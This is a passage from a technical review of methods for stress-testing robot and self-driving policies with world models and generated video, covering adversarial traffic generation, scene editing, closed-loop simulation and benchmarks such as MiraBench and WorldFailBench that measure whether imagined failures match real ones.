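| DiffusionDrive, collisions | 19.1% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DiffusionDrive, driving score | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

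All three models had the fewest collisions on adversarial footage when trained on the 100 per cent mixture, but they drove best in the closed-loop test when trained on the 25 or 50 per cent mixture. Even the 100 per cent mixture included some original scenes, because the system found usable conflicts for only 549 of the 700 training scenes. The closed-loop test covered ten scenes, with one training run per mixture, which is too little to establish which percentage is best. The results do show that fewer collisions on adversarial footage don't guarantee better driving.

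UniAD probably scored lower at high percentages because it learned abrupt manoeuvres that suited the adversarial scenes and then used them in ordinary traffic. Its comfort score fell from 0.81 with none of the mixture to 0.51 with 100 per cent, and its collision-avoidance score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. Excessive caution alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because UniAD completed more of its route with the 100 per cent mixture than with none, 54 per cent against 46.

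A policy can also look better than it is when it is tested on failures from the same source it trained on. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) finds that driving agents tend to do best on scenarios from the generator that trained them. In the table above, the training and test conflicts both come from RiskStage. Seo and colleagues' real-robot trials are more convincing here because they don't use the world model.

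### Over-caution

A policy that avoids every possible failure may give up a lot to prevent very little harm. Suppose lowering the coffee bag takes ten seconds longer than dropping it, and cleaning up a spill takes five minutes. If only time matters and lowering never causes a spill, lowering is worthwhile when more than one drop in 30 causes a spill. If only one drop in 10,000 does, the robot would spend nearly 28 extra hours lowering bags to avoid one five-minute clean-up.

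The careful placement would still be the best choice under the min-max rule, which doesn't account for probability. Seo and colleagues' weights are milder because a flagged demonstration keeps some influence, but they also don't depend on how common a failure is. Seo and colleagues report no loss of success on any task, but they don't report completion times, so the more successful policy could also be slower.

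Driving is harder because almost every manoeuvre could end badly. The car in the next lane could always swerve, and a policy trained to avoid every such crash might refuse to overtake or even to join a road. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that unrestricted worst-case training can leave a policy without a useful learning signal and make it too cautious, and proposes choosing scenarios that the policy can learn from at its current level. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* varies how aggressive the other cars are during training, and its agent completed more of its route than the agents it was compared with in every adversarial test.

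RiskStage's rule of keeping only avoidable conflicts also helps. When its search considered only the adversarial car, it found no way for the test car to avoid a crash in 15 per cent of conflicts. When it also considered the road and surrounding traffic, this fell to 1 per cent. But an avoidable crash can be extremely unlikely, so the rule doesn't determine how much caution is worthwhile.

For demonstrations, the weight could depend on the probability of failure. Guo, Lee and colleagues relate their loss to a standard rule for improving a policy without moving too far from the original:

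$$\pi^*(a\mid o)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\,\exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy, $A$ measures how much better an action is than that policy's average, and $\beta$ controls how far the new policy may move from the original. If an action's only drawback is a probability $p$ of failure, a natural weight is $e^{-kp}$, where $k$ is larger for more serious failures. With $k=4.6$, an action that fails half the time gets a weight of 0.1, one that fails 2 per cent of the time gets 0.91, and one that fails once in 10,000 times gets almost 1. For a collision with a pedestrian, $k$ would have to be thousands of times larger.

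A tester could use steering to flag demonstrations, then estimate $p$ for each one from 20 ordinary rollouts. Twenty rollouts are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000, and that difference matters much more when the failure is a collision than when a robot mishandles a bag of coffee.

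## Changing the traffic, the scene or the prompt instead of the noise

A noise search takes one starting scene and one action sequence as given and looks for a bad outcome. A tester can also change what the world model receives. Many newer models accept more than images and actions, which adds a term to the earlier formula:

$$\mathbf{o} \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{c}).$$

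Here $\mathbf{c}$ stands for any extra conditions, such as a text prompt or a map of where every other vehicle will be. The tester can add a hostile car to $\mathbf{c}$, feed in reckless actions as $\mathbf{a}$, or edit the starting image in $\mathbf{o}^{\text{hist}}$.

Adding a hostile car makes the scene harder, whereas steering the world model finds a bad outcome of an unchanged scene. If the car cuts in and the policy hits it despite having had time to react, a better policy would have seen the car and braked. When steering the world model makes coffee beans spill, the images contain no warning, so the policy could only have avoided the spill by acting more gently from the start. A policy can be good at reacting to visible hazards and still take hidden risks, or the reverse.

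### Hostile traffic first, video second

Generating video is slow, so Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Challenger*, search over simple paths on a map and render only the winner. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a recorded street from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives with 3D boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians. Pick one background vehicle at random as the adversary and leave everything else alone.
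2. Draw a batch of paths for it from a diffusion model trained on real driving. This model outputs waypoints, not video.
3. Simulate a controller trying to follow each path, using a model of how a vehicle of that size moves. The simulated motion replaces any path that the vehicle couldn't follow exactly.
4. Score the results, with penalties for leaving the road or hitting anything and a reward for passing close to the test car.
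5. Copy the best paths, add some noise, and let the diffusion model turn them into new variants. Repeat the simulation and scoring for several rounds.
6. Discard the scene if the final path hits anything, or if the test car could no longer drive its recorded route safely.
7. Render the scene from six cameras with MagicDriveDiT, a video generator that takes road maps and 3D boxes as input.

One scene took about 14 minutes on a server with four NVIDIA L20 chips, with nearly half of that spent on rendering. The search needs no gradients and does not query the policy under test, because it uses closeness as a stand-in for difficulty. Scoring and repeated rounds both made collisions more frequent. On 20 scenes, the driving model UniAD had a collision rate of 6.17 per cent with the full method, 3.49 per cent with a single round, and 0.13 per cent with several rounds but no scoring.

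Xu and colleagues built 156 adversarial scenes and tested four end-to-end planners, which are driving policies that go straight from camera images to a planned path. They also re-rendered the ordinary nuScenes scenes with the same generator, to see how much the generated images alone affect the planners. The figures below are average collision rates over a three-second plan:

| Planner | Recorded footage | Ordinary scenes, re-rendered | Adversarial scenes | Adversarial rate divided by re-rendered rate |
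|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 |

The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold increase for VAD, comes from comparing generated video with real footage. The increases are still large when the baseline is the re-rendered scenes, which are a fairer comparison because they have the same visual flaws as the adversarial ones.

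The test is open loop in the driving sense, with fixed camera footage, and a program checks whether each plan would have hit something. Because step 6 guarantees that the recorded route is safe, a planner that reproduced it exactly would get a perfect score even without reacting to the hostile car.

To test whether failures transfer between planners, Xu and colleagues took the scenes in which one planner failed and ran the other planners on them. The other planners failed in 44.7 to 85.1 per cent of these scenes, depending on the pair. These rates are hard to interpret without each planner's failure rate on the unfiltered scenes, because a scene counts as a failure if even one of its roughly 39 test moments contains a collision. If a planner collided in 2 per cent of moments and the collisions were independent, it would fail in about 55 per cent of scenes without any filtering. Collisions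 cluster, so the real figure would be lower.

### Designing scenes against one planner

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, include the planner in the search. They first examined why planners crash. Their main test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark with stationary, oncoming and side-on vehicles. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions there, and SparseDrive in 95.8 per cent, so missed detections explain few of the crashes.

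If perception is rarely the problem, the search can leave out the cameras. Seyam and colleagues replace each planner with a differentiable stand-in, or surrogate:

$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\phi(b)\big).$$

The input $b$ lists the positions and past motion of the vehicles, the lanes, the test car's own state and its navigation command. The planning head $f_{\text{head}}$ is the part of the real planner that chooses a path, copied and frozen. Normally it receives features computed from camera images. A small network, the adapter $A_\phi$, produces those features directly from $b$. Training runs the real planner on ordinary footage, records its features $z$ and its planned path $y$, and minimises

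$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lambda_f\,\|A_\phi(b) - z\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\|\hat{\pi}(b) - y\|^2.$$

The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, against about 90 million in each full planner, so gradients through the surrogate are cheap.

An attack is a list of accelerations and steering angles for one other vehicle. Gradient descent adjusts them so that the vehicle reaches a point on the test car's predicted path at the same moment as the test car. Other terms in the loss keep the vehicle on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. The surrogate replans several times during the attack, so the attack takes the test car's reactions into account.

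Repeated searches tend to find the same crash. To avoid this, the program sorts attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by approach angle and timing, and in each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the test car. The closest attack in the grid represents that street.

A separate geometric search looks for escape paths that clear the attacker by at least 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. The planner learns to imitate the widest one. If no such path exists, the team rejects the attack, which happened 15 per cent of the time. RiskStage keeps only avoidable conflicts for the same purpose.

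MagicDriveV2, a multi-camera video generator, renders the scene only after the search is finished. For 50 scenes, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and rendering took another 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that even a gradient-free search would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours with the renderer inside the loop.

The surrogate is a useful but rough copy of the planners. On ordinary footage, 60 per cent of the crashes it predicted for SparseDrive and 67 per cent of those it predicted for DiffusionDrive were real, although fewer than 2 per cent of the samples contained a crash. It missed a little under half of the real crashes. In the finished videos, the untrained SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and the untrained DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50, so many attacks that worked on the surrogate failed against the planners themselves.

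Seyam and colleagues then fine-tuned each planner on 50 scenes mixed with ordinary footage, and compared several sources for those scenes. These are collision rates on NeuroNCAP:

| Source of the 50 scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from small deviations, no hostile vehicle | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
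| Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks designed against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks designed against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Targeted attacks gave the best result for both planners, and performance on ordinary driving hardly changed. The paper attributes the gain to targeting the specific planner. This looks right for DiffusionDrive, which improved only 37 per cent as much with scenes designed against SparseDrive as with scenes designed against itself. But SparseDrive improved 78 per cent as much with scenes designed against DiffusionDrive, so for SparseDrive, having good adversarial scenes mattered more than which planner they targeted.

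Part of the gain comes from the escapes rather than the attacks. When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes but trained DiffusionDrive on the new escapes, its collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 per cent. It reached the same rate with attacks aimed at SparseDrive, a different planner, so those attacks were no more useful to DiffusionDrive than scripted ones with equally good escapes.

The row for Challenger's method shows that open-loop scores can mislead. Training on its scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Challenger's own test from 1.67 to 0.63 per cent, the lowest rate from any training data. In closed loop, the same planner crashed slightly more often than before, because it had learned to follow a recorded route that ignores the hostile car.

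These results come from two planners and one closed-loop benchmark, with a single hostile vehicle per scene and no pedestrians or cyclists. The attacks also apply only to vehicles whose motion fits a short list of controls, and nobody has a comparable list for the ways an object such as a bag of coffee can tip over. Some other methods steer traffic without producing images. For example, *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) guides a hostile car in closed loop using paths alone, which suits planners that take vehicle positions as input but not camera-based ones.

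### Reckless actions by the test car

A tester may also want to know what happens if the test car itself takes a dangerous action, such as steering into a wall. World models trained on real driving predict this poorly because their datasets contain few such actions. Given a dangerous action, the model may show the car staying on the road, which makes the action look safe.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with clips from CARLA, a conventional, open driving simulator where crashes do no damage. The team collected 88,000 short clips, some from a competent driving program and the rest from one that picks steering angles and speeds at random. They mixed these with about four million clips of real driving, so simulated footage makes up only around 2 per cent of the total. The real clips are meant to teach the model how streets look, and the simulated ones what bad driving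 leads to.

They made some changes to the training as well. For real clips with recorded paths, the model sees the path only half the time, so that it also learns to predict ordinary driving unaided. For simulated clips it always sees the path, since nothing in the earlier frames would let it guess a random swerve. An extra loss compares how the video changes over time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{N-j}\frac{1}{s}\,\big\|(\mathbf{d}_{i+j}-\mathbf{d}_i)-(\mathbf{x}_{i+j}-\mathbf{x}_i)\big\|^2\right].$$

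Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ real compressed frames, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the model's prediction of that frame, and $s$ scales the result by the typical amount of motion. A model that generates good-looking frames but moves the other cars incorrectly gets a high loss.

The simulated clips made the video follow the requested path more closely, at least for ordinary human paths, the only kind in this test. On 540 real clips from a dataset not used in training, the gap between the requested path and the one visible in the video was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulated clips and 0.86 with them. Real footage scores 0.58, presumably because estimating a path from video is imprecise.

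Yang and colleagues asked people which model's videos of dangerous paths looked more realistic and which followed the path better, and people clearly preferred ReSim's on both. This is reasonable evidence that the videos follow the given path, but much weaker evidence that the crashes are accurate, since most people have little idea what a particular collision at a given speed should look like through a windscreen.

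A second model, trained on CARLA's penalty scores, assigns a reward to each generated video. ReSim used this reward to choose between two driving policies' plans in 300 difficult scenarios where one policy succeeded and the other failed. The policies alone scored 47.7 and 47.2 on a standard driving measure, and a perfect chooser would have scored 94.2. ReSim scored 74.1, which means it picked the better plan in roughly 78 per cent of cases. Without the simulated clips it scored 69.7, or about 74 per cent of cases, and chance could explain some of that difference. Vista's built-in reward, based on disagreement between repeated videos, scored 59.2, less than the 66.8 from averaging the two plans.

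ReSim scores whatever actions it receives and doesn't search for anything, though it could also be the generator in a noise search. Its training data matters more here, because no search can find a crash that the world model hasn't learned to generate. Yang and colleagues also ran a policy in closed loop inside the model, but they only show examples and don't measure how well it works.

### Prompted scenes and closed-loop driving

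Some scenes are too rare for any traffic search to start near them. Waymo, the robotaxi company, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 with videos of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and an elephant in the road. The model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the route the car drives, rearrange the road and its other users, or use text to set the weather, the time of day or a whole scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam recording into what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up.

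Engineers can change the route and replay an incident, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. These capabilities could be very useful, but the announcement contains only demonstrations, without collision rates, a comparison with real drives or a count of how often the model generated the elephant incorrectly.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model in much more detail and includes some measurements. At each step, the driving policy outputs a path and a simulator called AlpaSim moves the vehicles on a map. The simulator then draws the lanes and a box for each road user from the camera's point of view. OmniDreams turns this drawing into realistic video, using the text prompt and its own recent frames to keep the appearance consistent. The new frames then go back to the policy.

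The model is fast enough to make this practical. After distillation to two denoising steps, the single-camera version generates 68 frames a second on one NVIDIA GB300 chip, so a 20-second drive at 30 frames a second takes about nine seconds. Vista takes a minute or two to generate 2.5 seconds of video on an older chip. At nine seconds each, the 149 random drives needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event that occurs in 2 per cent of drives would take about 22 minutes. With four cameras, the faster model generates only 12 frames a second on one chip, and the team used 16 chips to reach 105.

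The loop isn't perfectly closed. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at once, and the simulator fixes every vehicle's path until the next batch. For about half a second, the policy can't react to anything new, such as a child running into the road.

Basant and colleagues tested whether their model ranks policies in the same order as NuRec, an existing NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D. They ran four policies for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes and counted collisions and departures from the road. Both simulators gave the same order. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a random ordering would match one time in 24 and three of the four policies were the same driving model with four, two or one cameras. The count also ignored incidents more than 4 metres from the recorded route. This restricts the comparison to where a reconstruction is most reliable,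 but it leaves out the swerves that matter most in a stress test.

They examined those larger deviations only for image quality. As cars moved further from the recorded route, NuRec's video became much less realistic, while OmniDreams' video stayed fairly stable. The generated video still degrades over long drives. Even after additional training to reduce this drift, its score on a standard measure of difference from real footage, where lower is better, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds.

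The rare scenes in the paper are demonstrations, like Waymo's. When the team added an unusual object such as an animal to the first frame, the simulator's drawing had no box for it, and the conflicting inputs often caused visual errors. The team trained another version with some boxes randomly missing, so that it learned to keep objects moving without one. The published examples look plausible, but they include no policy results, so they don't show whether a policy would brake for the animal.

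In both systems, a person decides what to test, which can be something as unusual as an elephant. Neither publication describes a search that uses the policy's mistakes to choose the next scene, although OmniDreams looks fast enough for one.

### Editing a photograph of the robot's table

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of testing a robot policy by editing its camera images. The method estimates from a single edited image, without generating video, whether the policy is likely to work in the conditions shown.

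They start with images from the first moment of ordinary attempts and ask an image generator for a specific change, such as blue lighting or a person standing by the table. The generator makes four versions, and a VLM picks the best or rejects them all. The policy then processes the edited image $o$, and the program reads out its internal representation $\phi(o)$, a list of numbers. An anomaly score measures how far this is from the $k$ most similar training images:

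$$s(o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi(o), \phi(o_i)\big)\Big).$$

If the policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the program sets a threshold for how unusual an image is for the policy, chosen so that about 35 per cent of ordinary images exceed it. The predicted success rate after a change is the share of edited images that stay below the threshold. This crudely assumes that the policy fails on the 35 per cent of images that are most unusual for it, which is not guaranteed.

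Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on two grasping policies under 12 changes and checked its predictions with more than 500 real trials. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. For the first policy, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the real success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the change in table height would do more harm.

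The predicted rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The paper attributes both errors roughly to noise from having only about 20 real trials per condition, but noise of that size would produce an average error of about 10 points, which explains only the first. When the team replaced the edited images with real photographs of the changed scenes, the errors were 20 and 21 points, though with far fewer images. The editing therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of error. The errors may instead arise because an unusual image doesn't always lead to a failed grasp.

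The team also used the predictions to choose training data. It collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, and success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. Success also rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and backgrounds, where the team had collected no new demonstrations. The same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions might have produced some of these gains, and would be the natural comparison.

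Image editing can only vary what is visible. Majumdar and colleagues mention an object whose mass changes while its appearance stays the same, and the unknown amount of coffee in an opaque bag is the same kind of problem. A noise search can at least explore what the world model has learned about such hidden properties.

### Running the policy in an edited scene

Google DeepMind's later system, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), generates an imagined rollout instead of an anomaly score. The team fine-tuned the Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings so that it follows a sequence of robot poses. It generates all four of the robot's camera views together. The policy and the model take turns for eight seconds, and people judge whether the task succeeded. The team checked the results against more than 1,600 real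 trials on a two-armed robot.

The ordinary tests covered eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in Spanish. The imagined success rates ranked the policies nearly correctly and correlated strongly with the real rates, but were too low, as in Guo and colleagues' tests of Ctrl-World.

For the changed-scene tests, an image editor altered the overhead view, and a second version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. This avoids the inconsistencies that Majumdar and colleagues got from editing each camera's view separately. Each edit introduced a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table, making this one of the few tests of generated scenes against physical copies.

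For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The Pearson correlation between imagined and real success rates was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. But with only four kinds of change, a standard 95 per cent interval for the correlation includes zero, so the result is best read as showing that the simulator put four conditions in roughly the right order. Imagined and real comparisons between five policies also agreed well for the cloth and the toys, but were less informative for unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly.

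Besides the numbers, the videos showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar object, a banana. An anomaly score would have flagged the scene as difficult without revealing this error.

The safety tests looked for hazards that a robot can only recognise by combining the image with the instruction. The team generated scenes, each pairing an image with an instruction, and used Gemini to keep only those with such a hazard. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

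That is good evidence that the simulator can find real mistakes without endangering anyone. But Choromanski and colleagues present examples without reporting how many scenes they tried or how many simulated mistakes failed to appear on the real robot, so their results don't measure reliability. They also show a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles something else, and they name contact with small objects as a weakness.

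People chose what to vary in the changed-scene tests, and Gemini helped select the safety scenes. This choice is easier to automate in conventional simulators, because every object position is a number. For example, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches such numbers for scenes where a policy fails often, and excludes those where it never succeeds.

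### A hard scene with an unlucky outcome

A tester can combine the two approaches by editing the scene, letting the policy act in closed loop, and then holding those actions fixed while searching over the noise. This could reveal, for example, that a soft toy next to the container makes the policy release the coffee bag from higher up, and that this can lead to a spill.

Running ordinary rollouts before the noise search helps identify the cause of a failure. If 15 of 20 ordinary rollouts fail in the edited scene, the edit has exposed a weakness in the policy, and a noise search would add little. If all 20 succeed and only the steered rollout fails, the tester should run the same search on the unedited scene, because the edit may have had nothing to do with the failure.

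Changing both the traffic and the noise also makes the result less probable than either change alone. If a particular cut-in happens on one drive in 1,000 and leads to a crash one time in 1,000, that crash happens on one drive in a million. The penalties on the noise and the checks on the traffic are separate, so a scenario can pass both and still be too rare to be worth training on.

The table below compares the methods by what they change and what they can find.

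| Method | What the tester changes | Does the search use the policy's response? | Gradients needed? | What keeps the test plausible | Failures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise search (Seo and colleagues) | Initial noise | No, the actions are fixed | Yes, through the VLM | Penalties that keep the noise looking random | Bad outcomes of one scene and one action sequence |
| Xu and colleagues | Path of another vehicle | No, only distances and collisions on a map | No | Learned driving paths, vehicle motion limits, a safe recorded route | Bad plans near an aggressive driver |
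| Seyam and colleagues | Acceleration and steering of another vehicle | Yes, through the surrogate | Yes, through the surrogate | Vehicle motion limits and a required escape | Weaknesses of one planner's reactions to a vehicle |
| Yang and colleagues | Actions of the test car | No search | No | Training on real and simulated driving | Harmful results of reckless driving |
| Waymo; Basant and colleagues | Prompt, road layout, other road users or route | No search, but the policy reacts during the drive | No | The video model's training and a map of the scene | Mistakes in rare scenes that an engineer thinks of |
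| Majumdar and colleagues | Lighting, background, objects or table height in a photograph | No search, but the prediction uses the policy's internal representation | No | A VLM that checks each edit | Visible changes that the policy is likely to handle badly |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Objects, background, hazards or instruction | No search, but the policy reacts during the rollout | No | The image editor and a video model trained on robot footage | Wrong or unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar scenes |

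## Whether imagined failures match real ones

A stress test in generated video can be wrong in two ways. The world model may be unable to generate a failure that really happens, so a dangerous action passes the test. It may also generate a failure that could never happen, so a safe action fails. Benchmarks published in 2026 found both errors in ordinary rollouts, and some models make both, depending on the task. None of these benchmarks tested steered videos, so they provide only indirect evidence about steering.

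### Missing failures and invented failures

Let $p$ be the chance that an action sequence fails in reality, and let $q$ be the chance that it fails in the world model. Ordinary sampling estimates $q$, while a steered search looks for any video in which the failure happens.

Suppose that dropping the coffee bag spills beans 20 per cent of the time in reality, but only 2 per cent in the world model. Random videos would understate the risk tenfold, but a search might still find the spill. Steering can make up for an optimistic model only if $q$ is above zero.

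Suppose that in reality a gentle placement never spills anything, but in 1 per cent of generated videos the bottom of the bag dissolves and beans leak out. These videos barely affect a success rate, whereas a search for spilled beans targets them. The noise penalties don't exclude them, because ordinary random noise produces them too. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their search can steer within flawed videos and can miss outcomes that were absent from the training data.

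### Why training on successes produces optimism

People mostly record robot demonstrations to teach policies, so they keep the successes and often discard the rest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a world model trained on such data behaves roughly like a product of two factors:

$$p(\mathbf{o}\mid o_0,\mathbf{a}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\mathbf{o}\mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\mathbf{o}\mid o_0,\mathbf{a}).$$

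The first factor is what usually happens after the starting image $o_0$, and the second corrects for the actions $\mathbf{a}$. Suppose the bag is lifted in 95 per cent of training videos that start with a gripper above it, and the planned actions close the gripper 3 centimetres to one side. The model has learned to treat this offset as five times as likely in a failed grasp as in a successful one. The relative weights are 0.95 for success and 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for failure, so 79 per cent of the generated videos still show the bag rising.

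A short proof by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, makes the problem more precise. Let $f(x,a)$ be any predictor of success from a situation $x$ and an action $a$. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, $a=\pi(x)$, then the predictor

$$h(x) = f\big(x,\pi(x)\big)$$

ignores the action and fits the data exactly as well. The data can't penalise a model for lifting the bag after a missed grasp if they never show a miss and a hit from the same start. This holds even if the data include failures, because a model could attribute each failure to the scene. The proof shows only that an action-blind model is possible. A real network can also learn from similar scenes, and may do better.

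### Actions that ought to fail

*MiraBench* measures optimism by altering actions that worked. The tester takes a successful recording and changes the actions so that the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, loses the object while carrying it, makes unsteady contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots on the approach. The starting image stays the same. Optimism bias is then the chance that the generated video shows a success anyway:

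$$\text{OB} = \Pr\big(\text{generated video shows success} \,\big|\, \text{the actions really lead to failure}\big).$$

Yang and colleagues report failure preservation (1 − OB), the share of failures that a model still shows as failures. It was 12.8 to 48.7 per cent across six model configurations that take robot actions as input, so these models turned about half to seven-eighths of the failures into successes. Models that take text did better, at 30.8 to 87.2 per cent, but their test was easier because the written instruction described the mistake. Yang and colleagues did not test Ctrl-World.

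After further training on successful recordings of a humanoid robot, one model's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92 per cent, while its failure preservation fell from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent. This suggests it became worse at showing failures, which fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. The percentages are consistent with about 39 test cases, which would give the fall a margin of error of roughly 20 points. A model that completes only 14 per cent of its tasks will also preserve some failures because it rarely shows a success. The larger version of the same model preserved 12.8 per cent of failures both before and after the training.

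The benchmark also counts every altered action sequence as a failure, which isn't always right. Xu and colleagues applied the same kinds of alteration at several strengths and ran the results in the LIBERO simulator. On one group of tasks, 484 of the altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. If some of *MiraBench*'s alterations were as mild as some of these, some of the predicted successes it counts as optimism were correct.

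### How, where and when policies fail

In *WorldFailBench*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether world models reproduce policies' failures as well as their success rates. They ran the same policies in closed loop in seven world models and in a reference environment, then compared the failures. The most detailed results come from RoboTwin, a physics simulator with a two-armed robot, and cover 20 tasks and five policies, with 50 attempts for each combination. Two VLMs judged whether each generated attempt succeeded, an expert settled their disagreements, and two other experts labelled every failure.

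The first label is the type of failure. In a planning failure the robot chooses the wrong object or the wrong order of steps, and in an execution failure it attempts the right step and botches it. The second label is the stage at which the attempt went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing. For each policy and task, the stage error is

$$\text{SFE} = \sum_{s}\big|f_{\text{ref}}(s)-f_{\text{wm}}(s)\big|,$$

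where $f(s)$ is the share of all attempts, successes included, that failed at stage $s$. If a policy really drops the bag during transport in 30 per cent of attempts, and the world model instead shows it missing the grasp in 30 per cent, the error is 0.6, although the success rate is perfect.

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score zero, since policies behave differently from one run to the next. The team therefore ran the reference environment a second time and compared it with itself. Ctrl-World's figures are the most relevant here, since Seo and colleagues steer a version of that model:

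| Measure on RoboTwin | Range over seven world models | Ctrl-World | Reference run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in how often each failure type occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 17.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Stage error (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 0.633 to 0.817 | 0.633 | 0.094 |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.173 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of stage failures across policies | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.903 |

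Ctrl-World has the lowest stage error and the highest stage correlation of the seven, but both are still poor. Its stage correlation is only 0.095, so it is almost no help in working out which policy tends to fail at which stage. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66 per cent of real attempts. Ctrl-World showed that failure in 22 per cent of its imagined attempts and spread its other failures over all the remaining stages. Its total failure rate was nearly right, at 94 per cent against a real rate of 88 per cent.

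The success-rate correlation of 0.173 comes from a harder test than the correlations above 0.9 that other teams report. The team correlates success rates across five policies within each task, then averages over tasks, and three of the policies are versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data. The test's difficulty doesn't explain the low correlation, however, because the reference environment scored 0.942 against itself on the same test.

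### Small changes in the scene

The third part of *WorldFailBench* examines small changes that make a policy stop working. The team moved, rotated or resized one object in steps and looked for neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. They settled on 60 such pairs, remeasured them with new random seeds, and ran each world model ten times at each setting.

In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Of seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a decline of only 20 percentage points.

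Over all seven models, 400 of the 420 comparisons understated the change. Most of these understatements follow from how sharp the real changes were, so the count isn't strong evidence of a particular bias. When the team measured the pairs twice in the reference environment, the two results differed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average. This is possible only if the policies nearly always succeeded at one setting and nearly always failed at the other. No model can overstate a change of 100 points, so almost any error is an understatement. The comparisons also aren't independent, because they share the same 60 pairs.

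How often the models got the direction right is more informative:

| Object property changed | Range over seven world models | Ctrl-World | Reference run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 49.1% to 68.5% | 61.1% | 100% |
| Orientation | 25.6% to 59.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Size | 28.8% to 75.8% | 75.8% | 100% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and a model that predicts no change scores zero. Ctrl-World was therefore moderately useful for changes in size but worse than chance for rotations, which its developers had already named as a weakness.

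These tests change the scene, whereas a steered search usually compares actions in one scene. But a world model that fails to account for a 20-degree turn of a bottle may also fail to account for a 20-degree error in the angle at which a gripper closes.

The *WorldFailBench* team adapted every model using only expert demonstrations, while the Ctrl-World model that Seo and colleagues steer had also trained on failures of the tasks they tested. Its errors on those tasks are probably smaller, but there is no reason to expect smaller errors on other tasks.

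### When models invent failures

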